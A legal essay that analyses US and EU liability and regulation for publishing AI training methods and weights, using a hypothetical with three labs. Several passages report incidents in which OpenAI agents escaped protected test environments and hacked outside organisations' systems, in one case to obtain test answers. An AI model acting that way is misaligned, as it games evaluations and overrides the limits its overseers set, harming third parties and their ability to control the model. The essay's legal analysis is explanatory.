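American judges usually start from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), a decision of the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. Bernard Welch was a burglar who left home most evenings and returned with antiques, jewellery and precious metals, some of which he melted into ingots in the garage. His partner, Linda Hamilton, did the bookkeeping. Buyers made out their cheques to her, and her records showed money coming in but no payments to suppliers. Welch killed Michael Halberstam during one burglary. Hamilton wasn't there and may not have known about the killing, but the court held her liable for it.

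The court derived three elements from earlier cases. Someone must have committed a wrongful act that caused an injury. The defendant must have been generally aware, when she helped, that she was playing a part in something illegal or tortious (wrongful under tort law). She must also have knowingly and substantially assisted the wrong. To decide whether help was substantial, judges consider the nature of the wrong, the amount and duration of the help, whether the defendant was present, her relationship with the wrongdoer and her state of mind. Hamilton had lived with Welch for five years and helped him turn stolen goods into usable money, which every thief needs to do. She was liable for the killing as well as the burglaries because violence is a foreseeable risk of burglary.

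The patient can prove the first element if Lab C was negligent, but she would probably fail on the other two. Lab C had not yet cut any tests when Lab A published its method, so Lab A could not have known of any wrongdoing. California's courts are even stricter about knowledge. In *Casey v. U.S. Bank* (2005), an appeals court required actual knowledge of the specific wrong that the defendant assisted. Besides, Lab A's paper helped Lab B rather than Lab C, and Lab B did nothing wrong by catching up.

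A victim of direct misuse has an easier case to make. If a criminal uses Lab A's weights to break into a hospital's computers, the attack is clearly wrongful and the weights may have been essential to it. The dispute would be about whether Lab A knowingly helped.

### Three Supreme Court decisions

In *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the U.S. Supreme Court unanimously rejected a claim against Facebook, Twitter and Google over a terrorist attack. A gunman acting for ISIS had killed 39 people at the Reina nightclub in Istanbul on New Year's Day 2017. Relatives of one victim sued the companies under a 2016 statute that lets victims of terrorism sue anyone who aids and abets an attack. They said the companies had known for years that ISIS was recruiting and raising money on their platforms, and that the companies' algorithms had recommended ISIS videos and posts.

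Justice Clarence Thomas accepted that the companies knew they were playing some role in ISIS's activities, but he held that aiding and abetting means "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation in another's wrongdoing", which the families had not alleged. ISIS used the same services as more than a billion other people, and the families did not claim that the gunman had used any of them or that ISIS had used them to plan the attack. A defendant must have helped with the particular attack, not just helped ISIS in general, unless its help was so systematic that it contributed to every attack, as Hamilton's bookkeeping had contributed to every burglary.

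*Taamneh* also treats knowledge and assistance as a sliding scale, so the less a defendant helped, the more a plaintiff must prove about its state of mind. A court can more readily infer a guilty mind if the help was direct and extraordinary. This leaves some room for a claim over the release of model weights. Thomas stressed that the complaint against the platforms was mainly about their failure to remove ISIS. Releasing weights, however, is a deliberate act that can give an attacker most of what he needs. Thomas also left open the possibility that some goods are so dangerous that selling them to a terrorist group would amount to aiding a foreseeable attack.

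In *Smith & Wesson Brands v. Estados Unidos Mexicanos* (2025), Mexico sued American gun manufacturers over weapons that traffickers had smuggled to drug cartels. A federal statute protects manufacturers from most claims about the criminal misuse of guns, so Mexico had to show that they had aided illegal sales. According to the court's summary on FindLaw, a person who aids a crime must take an active step towards it and intend to make it easier. The court unanimously found that Mexico had not plausibly alleged this.

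According to the passages that The Volokh Conspiracy quotes, aiding and abetting usually concerns specific wrongful acts, and failing to prevent a crime rarely counts unless the defendant had a separate duty to act. Routine business that "incidentally" helps some criminals is also unlikely to count. The gun manufacturers that Mexico sued sold to wholesalers, who sold to dealers, and only some dealers supplied traffickers. Mexico also complained about pistols with names like Super El Jefe, but the court answered that guns cartels like may also appeal to many law-abiding buyers. A developer that advertises a model with few restrictions could make a similar argument, because many honest users dislike having a model refuse their requests.

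The court narrowed secondary liability again on 25 March 2026, in *Cox Communications v. Sony Music Entertainment*. Cox is an internet provider with about six million subscribers. Over about two years, Sony and other music companies had sent it 163,148 notices of illegal file-sharing on its connections. In that period, Cox cut off 32 subscribers for copyright infringement and hundreds of thousands for not paying their bills. A jury had awarded the music companies $1 billion.

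The Supreme Court reversed the judgment. Thomas, writing for seven justices in the opinion published by FindLaw, held that a service provider is liable for its users' infringement only if it intended them to use the service to infringe. A plaintiff can prove this intention only by showing that the provider actively encouraged infringement or tailored the service to it. A service with substantial lawful uses does not count as tailored to infringement. *U.S. Supreme Court Narrows Secondary Liability in Copyright Law* (Ochoa, 2026) notes that the majority seemingly rejected an older standard, under which knowing about infringement and materially contributing to it was enough for liability.

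A court that applied *Cox* to weights would protect almost any general-purpose model, but it might not protect one trained only to write extortion software. *Cox* interprets copyright law and the other two decisions interpret other federal statutes, so none of them binds a California court hearing an ordinary tort claim. *How Civil Aiding and Abetting Liability for Terrorist Activities Applies* quotes Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson's separate opinion in *Taamneh*, which called that decision "narrow in important respects". State judges will still find the three decisions persuasive, especially *Taamneh*, which rests on the same common law that they apply.

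### An offer to everyone, and help to someone

When Lab A publishes, it gives everyone the same material and learns almost nothing about who takes it. Suppose one in 100,000 people who download its weights is a criminal. A million downloads would then include ten criminals on average, and the chance that they include none would be about one in 22,000. Lab A can be practically certain that it is helping criminals, even though any particular recipient has only a 0.001 percent chance of being one.

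Justice Sonia Sotomayor addressed this kind of knowledge in a separate opinion in *Cox*, which Jackson joined. She would have kept ordinary aiding and abetting as a third basis for copyright liability. Under the common law, she explained, people who are substantially certain that something will result from their act can count as intending it. Someone who hands over a gun, knowing that the recipient will shoot somebody with it, may be liable for the shooting even without wanting anyone to be shot. Sotomayor concluded that the claim against Cox failed because the company knew only that someone would use a given connection to infringe copyright, not who. On her reasoning, Lab A's statistical certainty about its million downloads would not be enough either.

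Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, compares two American prosecutions to show which facts are evidence of intent. Staff at Backpage, a classified ads website, removed explicit wording from prostitution ads and coached advertisers on getting past its moderators. Several of its executives pleaded guilty or were convicted. Prosecutors also charged FedEx with shipping drugs for illegal online pharmacies after repeated official warnings, but dropped the case four days into the trial. FedEx had treated those pharmacies like its other customers. The guide highlights how detailed the help was, whether it mainly benefited criminals, and whether the company had built its business around them.

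Lab A would therefore face much more legal risk if it did something besides publishing. Suppose a user tells one of its engineers that he wants to break into a hospital's computers and steal records, and the engineer then helps him remove a model's safeguards. If the break-in disables equipment and a patient dies, Lab A could be liable for the death as well as the theft, because people who aid one wrong are also liable for other wrongs that are a foreseeable risk of the first. In the three-lab example, Lab A would be in a similar position if it learned that Lab C had ordered its staff to drop safety tests, and then sent engineers to help Lab C release its system on time.

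A supplier's guilty knowledge can sometimes be proved without any incriminating statement. *Taamneh* cites *Direct Sales v. United States* (1943), in which a company could be convicted of conspiracy for posting a doctor far more morphine than any normal practice would use. The size of the orders showed that the company knew he was distributing the drug illegally. A developer that publishes model weights receives no orders from which its knowledge could be inferred in this way. Prosecutors seem to accept the distinction, at least for now. In August 2025 Matthew Galeotti, then head of the Justice Department's criminal division, said in a speech about digital assets that "merely writing code, without ill-intent, is not a crime", and that the same was true of contributing to an open-source project.

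*Garcia v. Character Technologies* shows that a supplier with a closer relationship to a developer can face a lawsuit. Megan Garcia's 14-year-old son killed himself in February 2024 after long conversations with a chatbot on Character.AI, which lets users talk with fictional characters. She sued its developer and Google, which she called a co-creator of the technology, according to Claims Journal's *Court Says Google, AI Firm Must Face Mother's Lawsuit Over Suicide* (2025). In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let the claim that Google had aided and abetted the developer go ahead. She found it plausible that Google actually knew the product was defective, and pointed to the cloud services it had supplied, according to *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* on Eric Goldman's blog. The post adds that she could not consider at that early stage whether anyone had since fixed the problem.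 Google denied any part in designing or managing the app. The allegations concern one supplier, one known customer and one product, which is very different from a paper that anyone can read.

Under English law, knowingly helping someone commit a tort is not enough to create liability. In *Fish & Fish v Sea Shepherd UK* (2015), activists on a ship belonging to an American conservation group had freed bluefin tuna from a company's cages in the Mediterranean. The company sued a connected British charity that had raised £1,730 for the campaign. The UK Supreme Court held that people who assist a tort are liable only if they act with the wrongdoer to carry out a common design and their contribution is more than minimal, and it found that the charity had contributed too little. Lab A shares no design with Lab C, or with a criminal it has never heard of, so an English claim for assistance would fail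 even if Lab A foresaw the harm.

### Damages for what a publication contains

An award of damages is an act of the state, even though a private person asks for it. The Supreme Court established this in *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964), when it overturned a $500,000 libel award over factual errors in an advertisement. Since then, defendants have been able to rely on the First Amendment in tort cases about speech. Tone (2026) explains in *How does the First Amendment govern liability for AI?* that the court feared large awards would make people censor themselves, suppressing harmless statements along with harmful ones.

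*Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991) is the leading case on dangerous information. Two people went foraging with *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*, ate mushrooms the book described as safe and became so ill that they needed liver transplants. A federal appeals court rejected their claim that the book was a defective product. It reasoned that a book's paper and print may be a product, but the ideas in it are not. It also held that publishers have no duty to investigate whether their books are accurate. Tone cites similar results for a nursing textbook, a metalworking manual and the game Dungeons & Dragons.

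*Winter* helps Lab A, though not completely. Putnam neither wrote nor edited the mushroom guide, whereas Lab A wrote its own paper. Tone also defends the rule by arguing that readers can weigh an idea before they act on it. That makes sense for a forager with a guidebook, but the overdosed patient never saw Lab A's paper and had no chance to disregard it. Tone, whose article comes from FIRE, a free-speech campaign group, plays down this difference. But the concern about self-censorship applies no matter who gets hurt. If researchers had to pay whenever a published method eventually contributed to an accident, very little research would be safe to publish.

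The court in *Winter* also distinguished the guide from aeronautical charts, which other courts had treated as products. It compared a chart to a compass, and the guide to a book on how to use a compass. It added that software might also be a product if it fails to do what its designers intended. On this analogy, a methods paper is like the book, and Lab C's dosing system is like the compass, so the patient would face a strong First Amendment defence from Lab A but a much weaker one from Lab C.

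### Incitement and instruction

In *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969), the Supreme Court overturned the conviction of a Ku Klux Klan leader who had spoken of possible "revengeance" at a rally. It held that states may punish people for advocating lawbreaking only if their words are "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and are likely to produce it.

A federal appeals court applied the test to a magazine in *Herceg v. Hustler* (1987). A 14-year-old boy had died while apparently imitating a dangerous sexual practice described in an article, and a jury had awarded damages to his mother and a friend. The court reversed the verdict because the article, which repeatedly warned readers against the practice, did not urge anyone to try it.

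Lab A's paper is even further from incitement. It contains no call to break the law or skip a test, and Lab C's managers have months to think before they respond. But a paper could contain complete instructions for a weapon without encouraging anyone to build it, so if *Brandenburg* were the only exception to free speech, publishing the instructions would almost never lead to liability. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* comes close to that view when it predicts that, if chatbot output is speech, most tort claims will fail unless plaintiffs can prove incitement.

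*Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997) gave plaintiffs another way to hold a publisher liable. Paladin published *Hit Man*, a manual for contract killers. James Perry followed many of its instructions when he murdered a woman, her disabled son and the boy's nurse in Maryland in 1993, on behalf of the boy's father. To get a quick ruling on its free-speech defence, Paladin conceded that it had intended would-be criminals to use the book and that the book had helped Perry. The appeals court held that *Brandenburg* protects advocating ideas but not deliberately helping with a murder, and sent the case back for trial. Paladin settled in 1999 and stopped selling the book.

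*Rice* rarely applies to anyone else, mainly because Paladin conceded that it intended to help criminals. Lab A would never concede that, and if it published a general training method, no jury could sensibly infer such an intent. The court also suggested that when a defendant has published to the general public, the First Amendment might require proof of a criminal purpose, and not just that the defendant foresaw misuse. But it thought that even without the concession, a jury could have inferred Paladin's purpose from the book itself and how Paladin marketed it. A developer could run a similar risk if it released weights with a guide to attacking hospitals and advertised them to extortionists.

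Courts have occasionally held publishers liable for carelessness alone. In *Braun v. Soldier of Fortune* (1992), a magazine had to pay damages for printing a "gun for hire" advertisement that led to a murder. The appeals court allowed this because the advertisement itself made the danger clear to any reasonable publisher, without investigation. An ordinary paper about AI training contains nothing that would alert a publisher to danger in that way.

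### The attempt to suppress an article about the hydrogen bomb

An order forbidding publication is harder to justify constitutionally than a later claim for damages, because it keeps information from the public before anyone has proved it is harmful. The best-known American order against a technical article came in *United States v. Progressive* (1979). Howard Morland, a freelance journalist, had used public sources and interviews to work out how a hydrogen bomb operates, and *The Progressive*, a political magazine, planned to print his account. The government sued under the Atomic Energy Act, which restricts information about nuclear weapons even if a private person discovered it independently.

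Judge Robert Warren forbade *The Progressive* to publish the article because he feared it might help "a medium size nation to move faster in developing a hydrogen weapon", though he did not think it would let a reader build a bomb at home. The order lasted about six months. In September 1979 a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed another writer's letter containing much of the same information, and the government dropped the case before an appeals court had ruled. *The Progressive* then published the article.

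The case gives limited support to anyone who wants a court to stop Lab A. Warren relied on a specific statute and on the danger of nuclear war, and no similar statute makes a training method secret from the moment someone discovers it. The outcome also illustrates replaceability, since suppressing one account achieved little once another was available.

### Code, weights and model outputs

In the 1990s, American rules required a licence to export encryption software and treated posting it on the internet as an export. Daniel Bernstein, a mathematician, and Peter Junger, a law professor, each sued because they wanted to publish such programs. In *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* (1999), a federal appeals court held that source code, the form of a program that people write and read, was protected speech. The ruling lost its force when the court agreed to rehear the case, and the government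 relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), which is still good law, another appeals court held that the First Amendment protects source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas.

The legal protection for publishing code has limits, because code also makes machines do things. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), an appeals court treated a program for unlocking copy-protected DVDs as speech but still upheld an order barring a magazine publisher from posting it. The court applied a less demanding test because the order targeted what the program did, not any idea it expressed.

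No American appeals court appears to have decided whether the weights of an AI model are speech. *Junger* offers some support for protecting them, because researchers exchange and study weights. But unlike source code, which programmers can read, weights are billions of numbers that people learn little from reading, and most people download them to run them. Even if weights are speech, the reasoning in *Corley* would let a legislature restrict them for what they enable people to do, if the restriction served an important purpose and did not burden much more speech than necessary.

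Whether the First Amendment protects a model's answers is a separate question, which *Garcia* did not settle. Character Technologies argued that it protected its chatbot's words. Conway replied that she was "not prepared" to hold at that stage that the output was speech, but she allowed the company to rely on its users' right to receive it, according to an Associated Press story reposted in Value The Markets' *In lawsuit over teen's death, judge rejects arguments*. The companies agreed to settle in January 2026, as JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026) reports, so no appeals court reviewed her ruling. Tone mentions a tracker that counts nearly 100 liability cases against AI developers, and courts may answer the question in some of them.

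Tone proposes to separate what a system expresses from what it does. He accepts that ordinary tort law can deal with conduct such as that in one of his examples, where an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment and broke into other organisations' computers to find the answers to the test. The distinction seems sound, and it weakens the free-speech defence where released weights are most dangerous. If a model breaks into a hospital's network, the hospital's complaint is about the break-in rather than any idea the model expressed. The developer could still argue that releasing the weights was itself speech, but it would have to defend that argument separately.

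Sharkey (2024), in *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence*, argues that courts should treat AI as a product, whether or not it is tangible, because it can cause harm on an enormous scale. She adds that the developer of a general model may be liable as the supplier of a defective component when another company builds on it. In *Air & Liquid Systems v. DeVries* (2019), a maritime law case, the Supreme Court held that a manufacturer could have a duty to warn about asbestos parts that others would add to its turbines. Sharkey suggests that the maker of an image generator might similarly have to act if it learned that people were retraining the system to produce sexual images of children. Her argument applies to weights that end up inside the harmful system. The overdosed patient could not use it against Lab A, because Lab C's product contains nothing that Lab A made.

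### The European Union's Product Liability Directive

The European Union has settled by legislation some questions that American courts are still debating. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. It expressly counts software as a product and treats the provider of an AI system as a manufacturer. An injured person must prove a defect, damage and a causal link between them, but not negligence. If technical complexity makes this proof excessively difficult, a court can presume the defect or the causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely.

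These rules would help a European patient against Lab C, but not against Lab A. According to recital 13, in the directive's explanatory preamble, information is not a product. The recital excludes the content of digital files, such as e-books, and "the mere source code of software". A methods paper is information, so its author is not a manufacturer, however useful the paper is to competitors. A claimant could still sue Lab A for negligence under national law.

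Weights are harder to classify because they are not source code in the usual sense, but they closely resemble software when supplied with the program that runs them. The directive exempts free and open-source software developed or supplied outside a commercial activity. Under Recital 14, posting such software in an open repository does not in itself place it on the market, and supply by a non-profit organisation normally falls outside the rules. Supply is also commercial under the recital if users pay a price, or hand over personal data that the supplier uses for more than improving the software's security or compatibility.

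A university that posts a model for other researchers should therefore be exempt. Meta's position is less certain. It gives its Llama models away, but the directive also covers products supplied free of charge in the course of a commercial activity, and a company may release a model to strengthen the rest of its business. Llama's licence has also restricted who may use the model and for what, whereas recital 14 describes software that people can freely use, modify and redistribute. Courts will have to decide whether such a release is exempt. If it isn't, a disclaimer in the licence will not protect the developer from an injured person's claim.

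Under recital 15, a company that builds exempt software into a commercial product is liable for the software's defects, but the original developer is not. So if Lab C had built its dosing system on weights that a university released for research, and a fault in those weights caused the overdoses, then under the directive the patient could recover from Lab C but not from the university. If Lab A had supplied the weights commercially, the patient might also be able to sue Lab A as the manufacturer of a defective component.

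## Rules that apply without proof that a publication caused harm

Even under Europe's new product liability rules, an injured person has to trace the harm to a product. Police enforcing a speed limit, by contrast, can fine a driver without showing that the car hit anyone. The economist Steven Shavell's *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety* (1984) explains when such advance rules work better than lawsuits. Rules work better when the people who create a risk couldn't pay for the harm, or would probably escape a lawsuit because the harm is widely spread, appears late or is hard to attribute, while lawsuits work better when companies know more about the risk than officials do.

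Lab A fits both descriptions because it would probably escape a negligence claim but knows more about its own method than any official. Weil stresses officials' lack of knowledge. He argues that regulation is good at making companies adopt established safety practices but poor at making them look for new ones, and that no regulator can yet write rules that would make highly capable systems safe. Yet if a hundred publications each add $12 million of expected harm, the total is $1.2 billion, and the victims of an accident might be unable to recover anything from the publishers.

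A rule set in advance can intervene at different points in the three-lab example. It can keep Lab A's method from reaching Lab B, as a secrecy order does. It can require Lab C to finish its tests no matter how close Lab B gets, which is roughly what California, New York and the European Union are attempting. It can hold back all the leading companies at once, as the plaintiffs in a recent lawsuit want a judge to do. Or it can leave everyone free to act and charge them for the risk they create.

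### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, or SB 53, took effect on 1 January 2026. According to Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025), it was the first American law on the safety of frontier models. It applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, and most of its duties fall on those with annual revenue above $500 million.

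The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment of a frontier model" will materially contribute to a disaster. The disaster must kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. In that incident, a frontier model must do one of three things:

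- give expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- carry out a cyberattack, or something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evade the control of its developer or user.

The overdoses in the earlier example would not count, even though they injured thousands of people, because a dosing system with a hidden fault has not helped anyone make a weapon, committed the equivalent of a crime or escaped control.

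Suppose instead that Lab C's model escapes and causes a disaster that does meet the definition. Lab A's paper would still fall outside it, because publishing a paper is not developing, storing, using or deploying a model. Releasing weights does count as deploying a model, because under the act "deploy" includes making a model available to others for modification or copying. The definition of a qualifying disaster also doesn't expressly require the model Lab A deployed to be the one that caused it, so a lawyer could argue that Lab A must consider whether its release will provoke a rival into recklessness. But this reading is strained, because the act requires developers to assess what their own models can do and how their own safeguards work, and doesn't mention competitors' reactions.

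SB 53 also contains a limited version of the replaceability defence. A developer need not count the risk from information its model gives out if people can already find substantially similar information from a source other than a foundation model (a general-purpose AI model). The defence does not apply just because someone else would have published the information soon afterwards.

A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and must follow it. With each new model, it must also publish a report that summarises its risk assessments and their results, states how far outside evaluators were involved, and gives basic facts such as the model's release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions on use. The developer does not have to reveal its architecture, training data or training settings, so these disclosures would not help Lab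 B reproduce a method. They could reveal how capable a competitor's model is, which in the race models sometimes makes close rivals less careful. California's legislature viewed openness more favourably, and listed competition among the things that transparency can advance.

Developers may redact only what is necessary to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns permit, and keep the unredacted text for five years. A company can therefore usually comply without speeding up its rivals' work.

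In the three-lab example, the act mainly affects Lab C. If Lab C promises a test in its framework and then skips it, the company has broken the law whether or not anyone gets hurt. However, Lab C can rewrite its framework if it publishes the new version with a justification within 30 days. Only the state's attorney general can seek penalties, which are limited to $1 million per violation. In the earlier example, cutting tests already exposed Lab C to $50 million in additional expected damages, so a fine of up to $1 million would add little. Public embarrassment might matter more to a company that has to explain why it removed a safety test just as a competitor caught up.

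### New York's RAISE Act and the threat of federal pre-emption

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was not yet in force in December 2026. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) gives its starting date as 1 January 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would amend it, and signed the final version on 27 March 2026. Cooley's *New York's Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) reports that the act closely follows California's SB 53 in many respects but differs in a few important ways. For example, developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours, whereas California normally allows 15 days. The state's financial regulator can enforce the act and write further rules, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers*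 (2026).

The bill that New York's legislature passed in 2025 dealt more explicitly with intervening acts. It counted harm inflicted by another person against a developer only if the developer's activities were a substantial factor in the harm, the other person's conduct was a foreseeable and probable consequence of those activities, and the developer could reasonably have prevented or reduced the harm. In the running estimate, Lab A's publication had a 24 percent chance of making Lab C cut its tests, so the cut was not a probable consequence. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, written before the amendments, contrasted the bill's narrower "probable consequence" test with California's definition. The final act instead adopts some of California's key definitions.

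Congress could still override both states' laws. An executive order of December 2025 told federal officials to challenge state AI laws, but a president can't repeal a state statute. In June 2026 a bipartisan House proposal would have pre-empted state AI laws for three years (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). Congress had still not regulated AI by 12 November (Swenson, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, 2026). At the end of that month the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, was still fighting federal attempts at pre-emption (Broadband Breakfast, *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws*, 2026). SB 53 therefore remained in force, with no federal equivalent. On 29 September OpenAI and Anthropic signed a White House accord on outside safety checks, but it set no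 mandatory timeline or sanction (EconoTimes, *California Nonprofits Seek Court Limits on More Capable AI Systems*, 2026).

### The EU AI Act and its code of practice

The EU AI Act defines systemic risk as a risk that is specific to the high-impact capabilities of general-purpose models and that significantly affects the European market. The effect can come from a model's reach or from foreseeable harm to health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must be able to spread at scale along the "value chain", which includes the companies that build on a model. The act presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if training it took more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

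This definition is much broader than California's because it has no minimum number of deaths and could include a widespread fault in medical systems. But the risk must still come from the capabilities of the model under assessment. Lab C is part of the value chain if it builds its dosing system on Lab A's weights, but not if it only panics because Lab B has caught up. A recital in the act lists release strategies and the potential to remove safeguards among the factors that influence systemic risk, so a developer that posts weights must consider direct misuse.

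The EU AI Act requires more technical detail than California's SB 53, but most of it goes only to officials. A developer must document its model's design choices, training methods and computing power for the AI Office, the European Commission body that supervises these models. The office must protect trade secrets. The developer must also publish a summary of the training data. For models below the systemic-risk level, the act encourages publication by exempting developers from preparing the technical documentation for officials if they release the model under a free and open-source licence and publish its weights and information about its architecture and use.

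A voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, explains how developers can comply with the EU AI Act. Signatories must assess four risks in particular: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They publish summaries of their safety frameworks and model reports where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, but may remove commercially sensitive details or anything that would weaken their safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code. Meta refused, but must still comply with the act.

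Under the code's security chapter, one publication can also change other companies' duties. A signatory doesn't have to protect a model's weights against theft if the model is less capable than one whose weights anyone can download. This exemption is sensible because a thief would gain little, but it means each new release of powerful weights can relieve companies with weaker models of this duty.

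Since August 2026, the Commission has been able to fine developers who break these rules up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. How it will use that power is still uncertain. Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026) links to a report that the AI Office questioned OpenAI and Anthropic after their agents hacked outside organisations and that lawyers dispute whether the act applies to those incidents.

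### Export controls and secret inventions

American export controls come closer to restricting acceleration, since they are partly meant to keep foreign competitors behind. They cover technical knowledge as well as goods, and sharing controlled knowledge with a foreigner can require a licence even inside the United States. But the rules do not apply to unclassified technology and software that anyone can obtain without restriction, for example from a library, an open conference or a public website, with exceptions such as some encryption software.

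Lab A might need a licence to send controlled technical information to one company in Beijing, but not to post the same information where every company in the world can read it. The exemption for published information protects scientific exchange and avoids the constitutional problems of licensing speech. But it also means the controls do not prevent acceleration, because Lab B can read whatever Lab A posts.

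In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that would have controlled the weights of the most powerful closed models. The rule exempted published weights and closed models less capable than the best published ones. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule.

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 allows the US government to stop a publication before any harm occurs. If an agency such as the Defense Department concludes that disclosing an invention in a patent application would endanger national security, the Commissioner for Patents must order the inventor to keep the invention secret. The order lasts for a year, and the government can renew it. Inventors can seek compensation for losses it causes. An inventor who knowingly breaks the order faces up to two years in prison.

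The government can issue a secrecy order without proving that the publication would cause an accident that wouldn't otherwise happen. But these orders depend on a patent application. If Lab A publishes its method without applying for a patent, as AI researchers often do, the act gives officials no chance to stop it. Secrecy orders are also meant for dangers to national security, and Lab A's method might be harmless apart from the competition it causes.

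### Lawsuits that ask courts to stop development

Some plaintiffs are asking judges to impose restrictions that Congress has not imposed. On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI unit in San Francisco. EconoTimes reports that they want an order barring the companies from developing or deploying any system more capable than their best systems on that date. They also want to stop the companies from letting AI systems direct research into more capable ones.

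Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) opens with a July incident in which OpenAI's agents escaped from a protected environment and hacked another company's platform. It argues that the defendants understand their models too poorly to prevent such harm, and quotes warnings from their executives. California's Unfair Competition Law lets a court forbid business practices that break other laws. The plaintiffs argue that the defendants are creating a public nuisance, which Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026) describes as harm to public health and enjoyment.

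The groups don't have to prove that a particular model injured a particular person, but they must show that they lost money or property because of the practices they challenge. *Advocacy groups sue five AI companies* (Dino, 2026) reports their claim that advances in AI forced them to divert resources from planned work. The California Supreme Court accepted a similar loss in *California Medical Association v. Aetna* (2023), as long as an organisation spends the money to protect its existing mission and not merely to prepare the lawsuit.

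To establish a public nuisance in California, the nonprofits must also show that the companies' conduct was a substantial factor in causing harm to the public. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), an appeals court held paint companies liable for a nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for use inside homes despite knowing its dangers. Local governments did not have to show whose paint was in each house. That precedent would help the nonprofits connect an industry's conduct to a widespread danger, but they also have to persuade a judge that future disasters are likely enough to justify a freeze. Attorneys are doubtful, according to the Law360 headline "Sue To Stop AI Armageddon? Not So Fast, Attys Say".

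According to Bot Mutiny, the complaint calls five practices unlawful: self-improvement by AI systems, developing general or superhuman AI, and deploying systems that pose catastrophic risks, hack other people's computers or can escape control. Publishing research is not one of them. Posting weights could count as deploying such a system, but the claim is not based on openness. EconoTimes reports that the groups also blame competition for pushing companies towards more capable AI.

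If Lab C were a defendant, the order would stop it from releasing a more capable system too early, regardless of why it was rushing. But the order would bind only the defendants. If they kept publishing papers during the freeze, foreign developers and smaller American ones could use those papers to catch up. A plaintiff who also asked the judge to forbid the papers would face the strong constitutional objection to orders against publication.

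Florida's suit against OpenAI is mainly about ChatGPT's effect on its users. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI misrepresented ChatGPT's safety and reliability, and that the product helped mass shooters, encouraged suicides and made children dependent on it. The state seeks money and court orders against deceptive practices and a public nuisance. To prove deception, it must show that OpenAI's statements were likely to mislead reasonable consumers, but not that each customer relied on them. The nuisance claim requires a link between OpenAI's conduct and the harm to the public. The complaint blames the alleged harms on OpenAI's "quest to win the AI arms race", but it presents the race as OpenAI's motive for carelessness, not as a danger OpenAI created by publishing research or weights.

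In September Florida also asked the judge to bar OpenAI from developing new models without outside oversight. Claims Journal reports that the request was still pending in mid-November, and that eight other states had sued OpenAI in October. Those states want penalties and an order against self-improving models unless OpenAI can ensure that the models are aligned with human values. Both requests would apply to OpenAI, which is in Lab C's position, and would not help a court decide what Lab A may publish.

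### Why labs may not be free to agree to hold back

Labs that are worried about accelerating one another could agree to withhold dangerous methods. Each lab could then stop publishing without fearing that the others would take all the credit. But such an agreement might break antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors.

*Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (Huamani, 2026) reports on a suit filed in California on 18 September 2026. Four people who pay for AI subscriptions allege that the companies agreed to slow AI development, which would make subscriptions less valuable. The plaintiffs point mainly to 12 September, when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay calling for the industry to cooperate on slowing AI progress, and the heads of OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google DeepMind publicly agreed. They also point to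 a July statement in which senior employees of several leading labs acknowledged "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow" development. That statement is some evidence of the pressure on Lab C in the three-lab example, but not evidence that publications help create it.

The plaintiffs will have to prove an agreement. In *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), the US Supreme Court held that it isn't enough to allege that competitors behaved alike. If there was an agreement, good intentions may not make it lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers had agreed not to compete on price, and argued that cheap bids would lead to unsafe buildings. The court refused to consider whether competition was dangerous, because Congress had already decided in favour of competition.

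A promise to withhold papers differs from a price agreement because no company has to publish its research. But if Lab C and the other leading labs stopped publishing while still sharing methods among themselves, Lab B could complain that they had combined to keep it behind. It might help to limit the promise to instructions for dangerous misuse and let each lab decide for itself whether to publish ordinary methods.

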